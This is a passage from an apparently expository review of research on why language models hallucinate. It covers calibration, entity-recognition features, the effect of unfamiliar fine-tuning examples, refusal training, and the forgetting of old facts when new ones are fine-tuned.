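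OpenAI had found a similar change in GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterward. Kalai and Vempala see this as consistent with their result, which suggests that training that reduces hallucination should make calibration worse. The match is loose because a multiple-choice test measures a model's confidence in one of four answer letters, while their theory concerns how often a model writes each fact.

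Letting models reason before they answer also made calibration worse in mathematics. Models with only pretraining became underconfident. On school problems their most common answer was nearly always right, but the share of samples that gave it was often well below 100 percent. A model that has to work out its answers can't predict their distribution in advance, so the paper's explanation no longer applies.

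Good calibration doesn't guarantee a useful signal. Kalai and Vempala describe a weather forecaster who announces the yearly average chance of rain every day. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated but don't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella. Similarly, a model with 50 percent confidence in every answer could be calibrated, but its confidence wouldn't help decide which answers to withhold. Disagreement between samples may also fade during a long answer, since Chakrabarti found that samples differed less in meaning after a first unsupported claim.

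### Features for known and unknown names

Sampling 50 answers takes a lot of computation, and a model writing one answer has no access to the other 49. Researchers have therefore looked inside the model for signs that it lacks a fact. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many features that each tend to respond to one kind of input. They asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

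Some features responded almost only to known names and others almost only to unknown ones, across all four categories. In the smaller model, one feature was active on "LeBron James" and another on "Wilson Brown", an invented player. The feature for unknown names also responded to "Michael Joordan" and the film title *20 Angry Men*. Ferrando and colleagues found similar features in Llama 3.1 8B.

They then changed the strength of these features while the chat model answered 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the feature for unknown names made the smaller Gemma model refuse nearly every question, and removing it greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the feature for known names made the model invent details about Wilson Brown, whom it otherwise declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama.

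Ferrando and colleagues found the features with autoencoders trained on the model before it was tuned for chat, so pretraining had already produced a distinction between familiar and unfamiliar names. Fine-tuning seems to have connected that distinction to refusals. This supports the idea that a model can learn to abstain without first having to acquire a sense of what it knows. But the connection was incomplete. When asked outright whether it was sure it knew a name, the model leaned toward "yes" even for unknown names, and changing the features shifted its answer only slightly.

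A model can also recognize a name without having the particular fact it needs. It may have seen our composer's name in hundreds of concert programs and still not have his birthplace. Work at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, suggests how this could lead to a fabrication. According to IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*, Claude declined by default to answer unfamiliar questions, but circuits for known names could override the refusal, sometimes wrongly. Claude initially declined to answer a question about Michael Batkin, an invented person, but made up plausible details about him when the researchers artificially added signals of familiarity.

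To predict errors on individual questions, Ferrando and colleagues searched for a feature whose activation differed between right and wrong answers when the model didn't refuse. The best one, in a small Gemma chat model, was also active on ordinary text about undisclosed or unknown information. Comparing its activation on one right and one wrong answer identified the wrong one about 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. A model that used this feature alone to decide when to abstain would withhold many correct answers and give many wrong ones.

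### Wrong facts about famous people

Internal signals seem much worse at detecting errors about familiar subjects. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that says Barack Obama was born in Chicago. He was born in Honolulu, but the training text connects him with Chicago so often that the model may produce "Chicago" through the same internal process it uses to recall true facts about him.

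The researchers asked Llama-3-8B 12,293 factual questions, and it answered 3,506 correctly. For each wrong answer, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they attributed the error to an association with the name. "Detection" in the table is how often a method picked the wrong answer out of a pair of one right and one wrong answer.

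| | Errors from association | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Number of answers | 1,406 | 7,381 |
| Share of answers about the least popular subjects | 1% | 94% |
| Share of answers about the most popular subjects | 14% | 34% |
| Detection from internal signals and confidence | 48–69% | 86–93% |

This result is partly circular, because Cheang and colleagues defined errors from association by their resemblance to correct recall. But they found the same resemblance when they altered other parts of the model's internal activity. They also trained the model to refuse questions that had led to one type of error and answer those it had got right. It learned to refuse only 33 percent of the questions that had led to errors from association, compared with 82 percent of those that had led to other errors.

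An invented birthplace for an obscure composer would usually fall in the group that is easier to detect. Both the imitation argument and the count of rare facts were meant to explain this case, so the poor results for association do not undermine remedies aimed at it. Neither explanation accounts for the mistake about Obama, whose birthplace appears many times in the training text and was recorded correctly by his biographers. Association accounted for about 16 percent of all errors, but about 29 percent of those on the most popular subjects. Since people probably ask more often about famous subjects, training a model to abstain when it doesn't recognize a name could leave a larger share of everyday errors in place than the overall figures suggest.

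## How unfamiliar fine-tuning examples set the default answer

A pretrained model can distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones, but pretraining doesn't settle what it should say about the unfamiliar ones. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) argue in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* that fine-tuning settles this, and that the unfamiliar examples, whose answers the pretrained model does not know, matter most.

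### One guess for every unfamiliar question

A model that lacks the answer to a fine-tuning question could memorize it, but it can lower its loss more cheaply by learning what the answers to unfamiliar questions tend to look like. Kang and colleagues call the best answer of this kind an intelligent "blind guess", and define it as

P_unf(y) = the distribution P(y) that minimizes Σ L(P(y), sᵢ),

where the sum runs over the unfamiliar examples, y is a response, sᵢ is the training signal for example i, and L is the loss. The question does not appear in P(y), so the guess is the same for all unfamiliar questions. The hypothesis is that a model learns this guess during fine-tuning and returns to it whenever a user asks about something unfamiliar.

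What the guess looks like depends on the type of training:

- In SFT, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the target answer. If a share f(y) of the unfamiliar examples has the answer y, the average loss is −Σ f(y) log P(y), which is lowest when P(y) = f(y). The blind guess therefore copies the mix of target answers in the unfamiliar examples.
- In reinforcement learning, the blind guess is whatever response earns the highest average reward on the unfamiliar examples.
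- A reward model predicts the score that an answer deserves, and its blind guess is the mix of scores in its own unfamiliar examples.

The default answer learned through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is again an average over better-informed authors. This is the extreme case, in which the question gives no clue to what the author knew.

### Multiple-choice letters and "I don't know"

Kang and colleagues tested the hypothesis on Llama 2 7B with MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They counted a question as unfamiliar if the pretrained model gave the right letter a probability below about 70 percent, and fine-tuned on equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar questions. In one dataset, the target answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the other, the familiar questions had the same even spread, but the answers to the unfamiliar ones were half B and half C. A model trained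 on the second dataset can cut its loss on unfamiliar questions from two bits to one just by learning to guess only B or C.

Both models favored the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model moved toward equal probabilities for all four letters, and the second moved toward an equal split between B and C, even when the right answer was A or D.

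The second experiment used TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions. The pretrained model answered each question 12 times, and the researchers called a question unfamiliar if more than six answers were wrong. They made three versions of the fine-tuning data. The first gave the correct answer to every question. The second replaced the answers to unfamiliar questions with "I don't know". The third contained the same number of "I don't know" answers as the second but assigned them to questions at random.

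The first model gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar, while the second said "I don't know" more often. The third said "I don't know" equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions. Training examples answered with "I don't know" therefore help only if the model itself doesn't know the answers to those questions. Kang and colleagues report the same behavior in a second model, Mistral 7B, in the 2025 version of the paper.

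The TriviaQA researchers sorted answers only into right, wrong and "I don't know", so their results don't show whether the wrong answers ignored the question. *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) gives some examples that suggest wrong answers do draw on the question. An ordinarily fine-tuned model said that Hippolyte Le Bas died in Lyon (it was Paris) and that Blaine Willenborg was born in New York (it was Miami). A guess that ignored the question would not reliably name a city, let alone a French city for a French name. Real models seem to guess from whatever clues the question offers, and the formula describes the limiting case in which it offers none.

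### When guessing pays

In their reinforcement learning experiments, Kang and colleagues let the model abstain, either with a fifth option on MMLU or with "I don't know" on TriviaQA. A correct answer scored +2 and a wrong one scored -3. Abstaining scored -3 under one reward function and 0 under the other.

If the model has a probability p of being right, the expected reward for answering is

2p − 3(1 − p) = 5p − 3.

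When abstaining loses 3 points, answering is better for any p above zero. Even a blind guess among four letters loses only 1.75 points on average. When abstaining scores zero, answering is better only if 5p − 3 > 0, which means p must be above 60 percent. The same calculation gives a confidence threshold for other scoring rules.

As questions became less familiar, models trained with the first reward function guessed at random more often and those trained with the second abstained more often, as the arithmetic predicts. This trend does not show that they switched at 60 percent confidence. The models had also learned to abstain before reinforcement learning began. In the MMLU experiment, the researchers first trained the model to choose the fifth option half the time. Reinforcement learning then only had to teach it when to do so, which is easier than getting it to discover an answer it never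 gives.

### Reward models that guess low

"I don't know" is a poor answer to a request for a biography if the model knows half of the facts. A better target would include only those facts, but somebody would have to write one for every prompt. Reinforcement learning avoids this because it only needs a score for whatever the model writes. But checking every claim during training is slow and expensive, so developers usually train a reward model to predict the score.

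Unfamiliar training examples can also set a reward model's default prediction. Kang and colleagues trained two reward models to predict 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. All the unfamiliar answers were correct in the first model's training data and wrong in the second's. At test time, the first model predicted 1 for unfamiliar answers and the second predicted 0, whether or not the answers were correct.

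A reward model probably does more harm by scoring unfamiliar claims too high, which rewards the language model for inventing things, than by scoring them too low, which mostly teaches it to leave things out. Kang and colleagues therefore wanted a "conservative" reward model, which gives unfamiliar claims low scores.

Changing the source of the training texts made the reward model conservative. A standard reward model learned from texts by GPT-3.5, a stronger model from OpenAI. Those texts contain many true facts that Llama 2 7B hasn't learned, so a reward model built from Llama 2 7B learns that unfamiliar details often deserve high scores. GPT-3.5 is the better-informed author in this case, and its texts mislead the reward model. The conservative reward model learned from texts that Llama 2 7B had generated itself. Most of Llama 2 7B's claims about unfamiliar topics are false, so this reward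 model learns to associate unfamiliar claims with low scores.

Both reward models learned from 10,000 texts labeled by FActScore, an automatic checker that splits a text into separate claims and compares them with reference material. Each true claim added 2 points and each false one subtracted 3, so by the calculation above, a claim is worth including only if it is more than 60 percent likely to be true. The table shows the average share of true claims after training on two tasks.

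| | SFT only | RL with standard reward model | RL with conservative reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 47% | 53% | 64% |
| Plots of films and books | 45% | 54% | 80% |

The model trained with conservative rewards made far fewer false claims than the SFT model and at least as many true ones, so the reduction did not come simply from writing less. When asked about *Sam and Friends*, the SFT model invented a small, yellow, furry dog that lives with a boy named Jimmy. The other model described it as a series of short films featuring puppets, which is correct except for the format.

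Two features of the experiment may exaggerate the benefit. FActScore supplied both the training labels and the final results, so its systematic errors would favor both RL models. The conservative reward model also trained on texts that resembled the ones it later scored, and this alone could have made it more accurate than a reward model trained on GPT-3.5's writing.

### Imitating an author who can look things up

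The TriviaQA experiment supports a central part of the behavior-cloning argument, since models trained in the same way on the same questions produced either guesses or admissions of ignorance, depending on the target answers for unfamiliar questions. Goldberg's readers had left open what else a model learns from an example whose answer is new to it. The experiment indicates that at least part of this is a general habit of answering such questions.

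But the experiment doesn't show that fine-tuning on correct answers created the guessing. The researchers classed questions as unfamiliar when the pretrained model answered them wrongly, so the model was already guessing before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on correct answers may only have preserved the habit. The blind-guess hypothesis also doesn't require an author who knew more than the model. Confident wrong answers would teach the same habit if the model couldn't predict them. Well-informed authors matter in practice because they wrote most of the data.

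Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) varied the author's knowledge more directly in *FLAME*. They had Llama-2 7B write 500 biographies from memory and another set with a search tool, then fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each set. The tool made the training biographies much more accurate. On a set of test subjects, 55.4 percent of the pretrained model's claims were right with the tool, compared with 39.1 percent without it. Yet the copy trained on the search-assisted biographies was less accurate when both copies wrote from memory, with 35.7 percent of its claims right compared with 37.9 percent for the other copy.

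That gap is in the predicted direction, but it is small, and with 183 test subjects chance might explain it. Direct preference optimization produced a much larger gap. When Lin and colleagues trained the model to prefer search-aided biographies to unaided ones, its accuracy fell to 23.5 percent, with about 35 false claims per biography. When they trained it to prefer the more accurate of two unaided biographies, accuracy rose to 41.6 percent, with about 21 false claims. However, preference training isn't imitation, and this failure is closer to that of the standard reward model, since the preferred texts contained details the model could not verify.

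They also fine-tuned the much larger Llama-2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers to general requests. The share of true claims in its biographies fell from 53.1 to 44.7 percent. True claims per biography rose from 15.3 to 21.1, but false ones nearly doubled, from 13.5 to 26.8. Fine-tuning on the human answers seems to have led the model to make claims beyond what it had learned.

Lin and colleagues' remedy, FLAME, replaces the human answers to requests that call for facts with answers the pretrained model wrote itself. It keeps the human answers to all other requests and does not teach refusals. After the supervised stage, the 70-billion-parameter model made 19.5 false claims per biography instead of 26.8. It also made about one fewer true claim per biography and followed instructions about as well as before.

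Both studies leave some doubt about how widely the effect applies. Kang and colleagues used LoRA throughout, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Training all the weights for longer might let a model memorize more of the unfamiliar answers and rely less on a general guess. They also acknowledge that they trained each model for a single task and that their account covers only entirely unfamiliar questions, while many real questions are partly familiar.

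According to *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), models fine-tuned on widely known facts tend to be more accurate than models fine-tuned on obscure ones. But fine-tuning on new facts can also cause errors about facts a model already knew, so lower accuracy alone doesn't show that a model has learned to guess.

### Replacing answers with refusals

The most direct way to use the blind guess is to make it a refusal. R-Tuning has the pretrained model answer every training question once, then compares its answers with the correct ones. In one variant, Zhang and colleagues replaced the target answer with a phrase such as "The answer is unknown" wherever the model had been wrong. They tested this on MMLU and on ParaRel, a set of factual questions such as which country a person is a citizen of.

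The table compares the resulting model with one fine-tuned in the ordinary way, both built on LLaMA-13B. The shares are percentages of all test questions, calculated from the published accuracy and answer rates.

| | Ordinary: right | Ordinary: wrong | With refusals: right | With refusals: wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, trained topics | 67 | 33 | 38 | 6 | 56 |
| ParaRel, new topics | 42 | 58 | 23 | 7 | 70 |
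| MMLU, trained topics | 43 | 57 | 24 | 18 | 57 |
| MMLU, new topics | 51 | 49 | 33 | 16 | 52 |

Relabeling removed between two thirds and nine tenths of the wrong answers, including on topics the fine-tuning data did not cover. It also removed 36 to 45 percent of the right ones. Some of these refusals were appropriate because the right answer had been a lucky guess, particularly on MMLU, where a blind guess is right a quarter of the time. If every wrong answer on MMLU were a blind guess, there would be one lucky guess for every three wrong answers, and lucky guesses would make up more than half of the lost right answers.

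Luck explains much less on ParaRel, which isn't multiple choice. Outdated labels are a likelier cause. The pretrained model got 42 percent of the questions on trained topics right, and the relabeled model answered 44 percent of them. But ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of right answers to 67 percent, so many questions the pretrained model had gotten wrong became answerable during training, and by then the relabeled model had learned to refuse them.

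Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, call this a dynamic conflict. When they fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct only on MMLU questions it already answered well, it still improved on 69 percent of the questions on which it had given the right answer a probability below one half. They also describe a static conflict, in which two very similar questions get different labels because the model happened to get one right and the other wrong. The model can't tell them apart, so it may learn to refuse both. They cite earlier work in which relabeling cut accuracy from 45 to 29 percent on TriviaQA and from 25 to 16 percent on Natural Questions.

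They first fine-tune the model briefly as a trial, then drop from the refusal set any question on which it improved. Of the rest, they train the model to refuse the questions it answered with the least certainty, and they keep the original answers where it was both right and most certain. This reduces the overlap between the two groups but leaves fewer examples to train on.

The main version of R-Tuning keeps the correct answer as the target instead of replacing it, and adds "I am sure" or "I am unsure" depending on whether the pretrained model had answered correctly. When the model is unsure, the user still sees its guess, along with a warning. This training made LLaMA-13B much better at ranking its right answers above its wrong ones on MMLU and on new ParaRel topics. It made almost no difference on the ParaRel topics used in training, where ordinary fine-tuning already ranked the answers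 well.

Zhang and colleagues regard refusal as a general skill. After R-Tuning, LLaMA-13B declined 98 percent of questions about invented things, such as the lifespan of an animal called the Leogoteo, compared with 2 percent after ordinary fine-tuning. Refusal generalized less well in a later experiment, reported in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), where half of the training prompts contained an instruction to say "I don't know" when a question had no answer. When the researchers removed that instruction from the test prompts, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero, apparently because it had learned to associate refusing with the instruction rather than with not knowing the answer.

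### Removing single claims from the training answers

A long answer usually mixes facts that a model knows with facts that it doesn't, so replacing the whole answer also discards the facts it knows. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) edited the answers claim by claim. Their method, Recall Rewrite, uses a stronger model to turn each factual claim into five questions. The model to be fine-tuned answers each question twice. A claim counts as known if at least two of the five questions get an answer that supports it and no more than two get an answer that contradicts it. The stronger model then rewrites the text without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little remains.

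They applied this to 3,468 human-written answers and the base model Qwen 3 4B. In those answers, 79 percent of the factual claims were familiar to the model, and removing the unfamiliar ones had a large effect. The table compares models that each wrote biographies of the same 500 people. Its counts of false claims are calculated from the published number and share of supported claims.

| Training answers | Refusals | True claims | False claims | Share true |
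|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 4 | 5,061 | about 9,000 | 36% |
| Model's own (FLAME) | 6 | 5,066 | about 9,800 | 34% |
| Human-written, low-probability claims removed | 3 | 5,043 | about 6,100 | 45% |
| Human-written, unrecalled claims removed (Recall Rewrite) | 252 | 2,561 | about 2,000 | 56% |

Recall Rewrite removed more than three quarters of the false claims and half of the true ones. The model refused to write about half of the people, but Becker and colleagues found that almost all of them were people about whom the ordinary model made things up. On a second test with more varied subjects, it also refused some well-known ones. The method in the third row, which removes claims that the model gives a low probability, prevented fewer false claims but lost almost no true ones.

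FLAME did not help here, although it had helped Llama-2 70B. One possible reason is that a small model's own answers contain more fabrications, so training on them reinforces fabrication more. Extrapolating from one model size to another is therefore risky. Becker and colleagues found that training only on known claims also reduced false ones in a 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo 3. The largest model in any of these experiments is still the 70-billion-parameter model from 2024. A larger model would know more of the claims in its training answers, which should leave fewer unfamiliar examples to learn from. The blind-guess hypothesis implies that those few examples would still determine what the model says when it doesn't know the answer.

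## How fine-tuning on new facts causes errors about old ones

Fine-tuning a model on unfamiliar facts affects how it answers unfamiliar questions, and can also make it get questions wrong that it used to answer correctly. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) ran the founding experiment on this effect in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, testing Schulman's and Goldberg's conjecture that training a model on answers it doesn't know teaches it to make answers up.

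### Four degrees of knowing a fact

The model was PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized pretrained model from Google. The questions came from EntityQuestions, a dataset of short questions about birthplaces, spouses, capitals, record labels and other facts, built from entries in the Wikidata database. Gekhman and colleagues used 12 kinds of question for training and testing.

To find out which answers the model already had, they first gave it each question in ten different prompts, each containing four worked examples of the same kind. For each prompt they recorded one answer made by always taking the most probable token, and 16 sampled with some randomness. That gave 170 answers per question, which they sorted as follows.

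| Category | Most probable answer | Sampled answers | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Right with every prompt | Not needed | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? |
| Maybe known | Right with some prompts | Not needed | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? |
| Weakly known | Always wrong | Sometimes right | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? |
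| Unknown | Always wrong | Always wrong | 36% | Where is Benedict located? |

An answer had to match the reference exactly, so a few correct paraphrases counted as wrong, but 90 of 100 sampled mismatches were real errors. The "unknown" label was also fairly reliable, since no fine-tuned model got more than 3.2 percent of the unknown test questions right.

Gekhman and colleagues then fine-tuned all of the model's weights on sets of 6,142 questions, varying the share that was unknown. No person or place appeared in both the training and the test questions, so the model had to answer the test questions from what it had learned in pretraining.

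### Late learning and late harm

The model learned the unknown examples much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on new questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the training set, when it had learned most of the known examples and only a few of the unknown ones. Stopping there made the unknown examples almost harmless, and training without them gave nearly the same accuracy. After 50 passes, when the model had learned everything in the set, the unknown examples had lowered its accuracy considerably, and the drop was larger when they made up more of the set.

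A simple regression summarizes the pattern:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

Here K is the share of the whole training set made up of known examples that the model has learned, and U is the same for unknown examples. Suppose half of the set is unknown, and early in training the model has learned 90 percent of the known half and 10 percent of the unknown half (these two percentages are invented). Then K is 0.45, U is 0.05, and the formula gives 39.8 percent. Once the model has learned every example, K and U are both 0.5 and the formula gives 36.4 percent.

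The measured accuracy for this mixture fell from 43.0 to 38.8 percent. The formula's predictions are therefore a few points too low at both stages, but the predicted decline is roughly the right size. Since U rises with training time, the regression alone couldn't separate the effect of learning unknown facts from the effect of training too long. Removing the unknown examples does separate them, because models trained for 50 passes on known examples alone lost very little accuracy.

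The damage is plainest in a model that trained only on unknown facts. The table gives its accuracy in percent.

| Test questions | Early stopping | After 50 passes |
|---|---|---|
| All | 37.5 | 25.8 |
| Highly known | 95.6 | 55.8 |
| Maybe known | 52.9 | 36.6 |
| Weakly known | 6.5 | 12.2 |
| Unknown | 0.6 | 3.2 |

Training on maybe-known facts gave the highest accuracy, 43.6 percent with early stopping and 43.2 percent after 50 passes, compared with 40.5 and 40.0 percent for highly known facts. Training on facts the model only sometimes recalls seems to help it recall other facts of that kind.

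Even this training may reduce a model's accuracy on old facts. In *Gradual Learning*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Qwen2-7B, an open model, only on maybe-known facts. Of 34,426 facts that had been highly known, 79 percent stayed in that category, and 9 percent dropped so far that the model's most probable answer was never right. For LLaMA3-8B, 86 percent stayed and 1 percent dropped that far. Some of this movement is noise, because retesting an unchanged model also shifts facts between categories.

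### Forgetting where the theory predicted fabrication

If the behavior-cloning argument is right, fine-tuning on new facts should increase fabrication, but Gekhman and colleagues measured factual forgetting. Their experiment could hardly have detected a rise in fabrication. The pretrained model had answered each unknown question wrong in all 170 attempts, so its error rate on those questions could not rise. In the table, it falls slightly. We can tell whether fine-tuning made a model more likely to guess only if the model can abstain and sometimes does.

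Gekhman and colleagues nonetheless took the spread of the harm as support for the behavioral explanation. They tested the models on seven kinds of question absent from the training set. Learning the locations of unfamiliar places, for example, made the model worse at naming an organization's founder. Losses on these questions reached 6 points, compared with 14 on the kinds used in training. The researchers concluded that the model was probably learning to produce answers without grounding them in what it knew. But damage to stored facts could spread in the same way if the network keeps facts about places and founders in the same weights.

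They also tried replacing the answers to unknown training questions with "I don't know". The outcomes for the half-unknown training set were as follows, as shares of all test questions (the figures for the relabeled set are calculated from the published accuracy and answer rates).

| Training answers for unknown facts | Stage | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | Early stopping | 43% | 57% | 0% |
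| Correct answers | After 50 passes | 39% | 61% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | Early stopping | 36% | 22% | 41% |
| "I don't know" | After 50 passes | 34% | 21% | 44% |

On the questions it chose to answer, the relabeled model was 61.8 percent accurate at both stages, so the late decline disappeared. This doesn't show what caused the decline, because relabeling removes both the examples of answering without knowledge and the new facts. It would prevent the decline whether the cause was a habit of guessing or new facts overwriting old ones.

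### Overconfidence about strangers

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tracked how both problems develop in a model with 44 million weights, small enough to train from scratch. They trained it on invented biographies that gave each person's birthdate, birthplace, university, subject, employer and city. They then tested how well it predicted these details in sentences it had not been trained on.

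A model with no information about a particular person should predict each detail from its overall frequency, giving common birthplaces more probability than rare ones. The small model did this for everyone at first. As it began to learn facts about the people in its training text, it also became confident in wrong predictions about people who were not in that text. It was still less confident about them than about the people in the text, so some signal of unfamiliarity remained.

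The imitation argument explains overconfident wording, but not why the model's probability distributions became too narrow here. This may be because the training text described the same people over and over. Once all of them had appeared, the text introduced no one new, so training never penalized overconfidence about unfamiliar people. Ordinary web text keeps introducing new names, which may be why *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* found large pretrained models well calibrated.

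Zucchet and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on biographies of new people. Within a few hundred steps, its performance on the original people collapsed, though it had learned very little about the new ones. Adding more new people made the collapse worse. Mixing in biographies of the original people (replay) reduced the final loss but did not prevent the initial drop. Fine-tuning only on some of the original people did no comparable damage.

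The harm came earlier here than in the PaLM 2-S experiment, where it came late. Zucchet and colleagues attribute the early collapse to the model's overconfidence about people who weren't in its original training data. Correcting that overconfidence takes many training steps, which damage the model's recall of old facts before it has learned new ones.

They also looked for where the damage occurs. A typical language model alternates between attention layers, which carry information from one word to another, and feed-forward layers, which process each word separately and seem to store many of the facts. The attention patterns changed very little during fine-tuning, and a tiny network with no attention layers showed the same collapse on a simple memory task. The most likely explanation is therefore that new entries in the feed-forward layers corrupt the old ones.

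### Which new facts do the most damage

In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) varied the kind of fact and the kind of task separately. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a subject of study and a university. They first trained the open model Qwen2.5-1.5B on biographies of 2,000 of these people. They then used half of these 2,000 for known facts in fine-tuning and the other half for test questions. The remaining 1,000 people were new to the model when fine-tuning began.

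A baseline model was fine-tuned only on questions about people it had already learned about. In other versions, all the questions about one attribute, such as the university, were about people the model had not learned about. After three passes through the training data, accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half for the test people, whose universities the model had learned before fine-tuning. Accuracy on the other attributes and on real-world questions also fell, but by less.

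Dang and colleagues found that the number of unknown examples mattered less than whether the data also included known examples of the same kind. Accuracy declined gently when they made a small share of the university questions unknown and kept the known ones, but it fell steeply when they used the same few unknown questions and removed the known ones.

Models trained on unknown people attended less to the person's name when producing an answer, and their accuracy dropped along with their attention. One plausible reason is that a stranger's name doesn't help predict their university until the model has memorized the pair. Until then, the model can reduce the loss by ignoring the name and guessing among universities, as in the blind-guess account. Having a few known people in the same group raises the loss from this shortcut, since their names do predict the answer. If this is right, a model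 that learns to ignore the names of strangers also starts to ignore the names of people it knows.

A drop in attention to names can't fully explain the errors. Penalizing changes in the attention layers' output reduced the damage on the affected attribute and on real-world questions, but attention to names fell even further on the real-world questions.

At least some of the lost facts were still in the network. Dang and colleagues trained a model mostly on unknown people, with known people in the final fifth of the training data. It did nearly as well on the invented biographies as a model trained only on known people, and clearly better than a model that saw the same examples in random order. Recall also recovered for attributes that the final examples did not cover. Practicing one fact cannot restore an unrelated fact that has been erased, so the earlier training must have impaired recall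 more generally.

They also wrote variants of their reasoning tasks to test how the errors spread from one question to another. The spread depended much more on shared wording than on shared meaning. After training on unknown people, accuracy fell by 25.6 percent on the original task. On variants with similar wording, it fell by 18.8 percent when the meaning was the same and 16.6 percent when the meaning was different. On variants with different wording, it fell by only 6.7 percent when the meaning was the same and 5.9 percent when it was different.

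### Learning new facts while keeping old ones

Kaplan and colleagues treat the problem as one of continual learning, the field that studies how a network can learn new things without losing old ones. They repeated the experiment of Gekhman and colleagues with open models, mainly Qwen 2.5-1.5B. The training set contained 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts. They measured how much the model forgot by testing it on highly known facts that were not in the training set.

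Accuracy on these held-out facts rose to 93 percent while the model learned the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new facts. When the training set contained only known facts, accuracy stayed at about 96 percent. Two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, ended 11 to 12 points below the same models trained only on known facts. Accuracy fell more on facts that the models had known less securely. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy on maybe-known facts fell from about 64 to 43 percent.

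If a developer wants to teach a format and doesn't need the model to learn new facts, one remedy is to update only the attention layers. If the new facts matter, Kaplan and colleagues recommend self-distillation. They first train the model for one pass on known facts, so that it learns the format, and save a frozen copy as a teacher. They then train the model on all the facts with the loss

loss = next-token loss + λ × KL(teacher ‖ student),

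where the KL term penalizes predictions that differ from the frozen copy's, and λ sets the strength of the penalty (1 in the main experiments). Unlike the teachers in the mathematics experiments, which saw a worked solution, this teacher has no extra information. It only preserves the predictions that the model made before it learned the new facts.

| Training method | New facts learned | Held-out facts still right |
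|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| LoRA | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |

Self-distillation cut forgetting from about 15 points to about 2, while the model still learned nearly all the new facts. LoRA did best among the methods that restrict changes to the weights rather than to the predictions, but it recovered only about 5 points. Attention-only training avoided forgetting because the model learned almost no new facts. When the researchers trained smaller parts of the network, forgetting also rose with the number of new facts learned.

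The paper is inconsistent about attention-only training. Its main results and one appendix show that updating the whole attention block prevents forgetting, but according to another appendix, this works only when one updates a single component of the block. Training only on known facts reduced accuracy on weakly known facts from about 16 percent to 4 or 5 percent, perhaps because the training involved only easy recall.

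### Forgetting in ordinary instruction data

Because most fine-tuning data does not consist of short questions about places and films, Kaplan and colleagues also trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a dataset of general instructions and answers in which facts appear only in passing. Another language model picked out examples with factual content and wrote questions about them. The researchers set some of these questions aside and used the 229 that the original model answered well.

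Ordinary SFT raised accuracy on these questions from 82 percent to a peak of 86.9 percent, then lowered it to 79.5 percent by the end of training, a loss of 7.4 points from the peak. Self-distillation ended at 85.2 percent, 1.7 points below that peak, and attention-only training ended at 86.0 percent, 0.9 points below it.

These results point the same way as the main experiment, but they are much weaker evidence. Ordinary SFT ended 2.6 points below its starting accuracy, a loss of about six questions out of 229. It finished about 13 questions behind self-distillation, with only one run of each method. Stopping the ordinary SFT run two passes earlier would have given the highest accuracy of all.

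Both remedies, self-distillation and attention-only training, kept most of the benefit of instruction training. A language model acting as judge preferred the original model's answers to the dataset's reference answers 38.8 percent of the time. That rose to 50.5 percent after ordinary SFT, 52.3 after self-distillation and 47.2 after attention-only training. The test used only 200 instructions, and the original model's own score varied by two points between runs, so self-distillation's small lead is little evidence that it works better than ordinary SFT.

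### Bergadena and Loc_fcfb46ee

Kaplan and colleagues compared three explanations of the forgetting. The behavior-cloning explanation is that every training example rewards the model for giving an answer, so the model drifts toward answering without using what it knows. If so, the harm should be about the same whatever the new facts look like. If the cause is limited capacity, new facts crowd out old ones, and the harm should grow with the number of new facts and be spread evenly across old facts. If the cause is interference, new facts should mainly damage stored facts that the network represents similarly.

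To separate these, the researchers invented places and assigned each to a real country at random. Some had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" (Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The questions were otherwise identical, and the number of new places ranged from a thousand to a million.

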